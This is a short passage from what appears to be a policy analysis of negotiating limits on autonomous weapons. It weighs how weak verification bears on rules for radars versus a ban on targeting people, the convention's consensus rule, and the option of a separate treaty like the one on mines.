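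Weak verification is therefore a stronger objection to strict rules on radars than to a ban on targeting people. Governments could agree on the ban first and keep negotiating about radars. Even that is difficult under the convention's consensus rule, because one country can hold up an agreement that all the others would keep. Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with mines, but the countries with the most advanced drones would probably not join.
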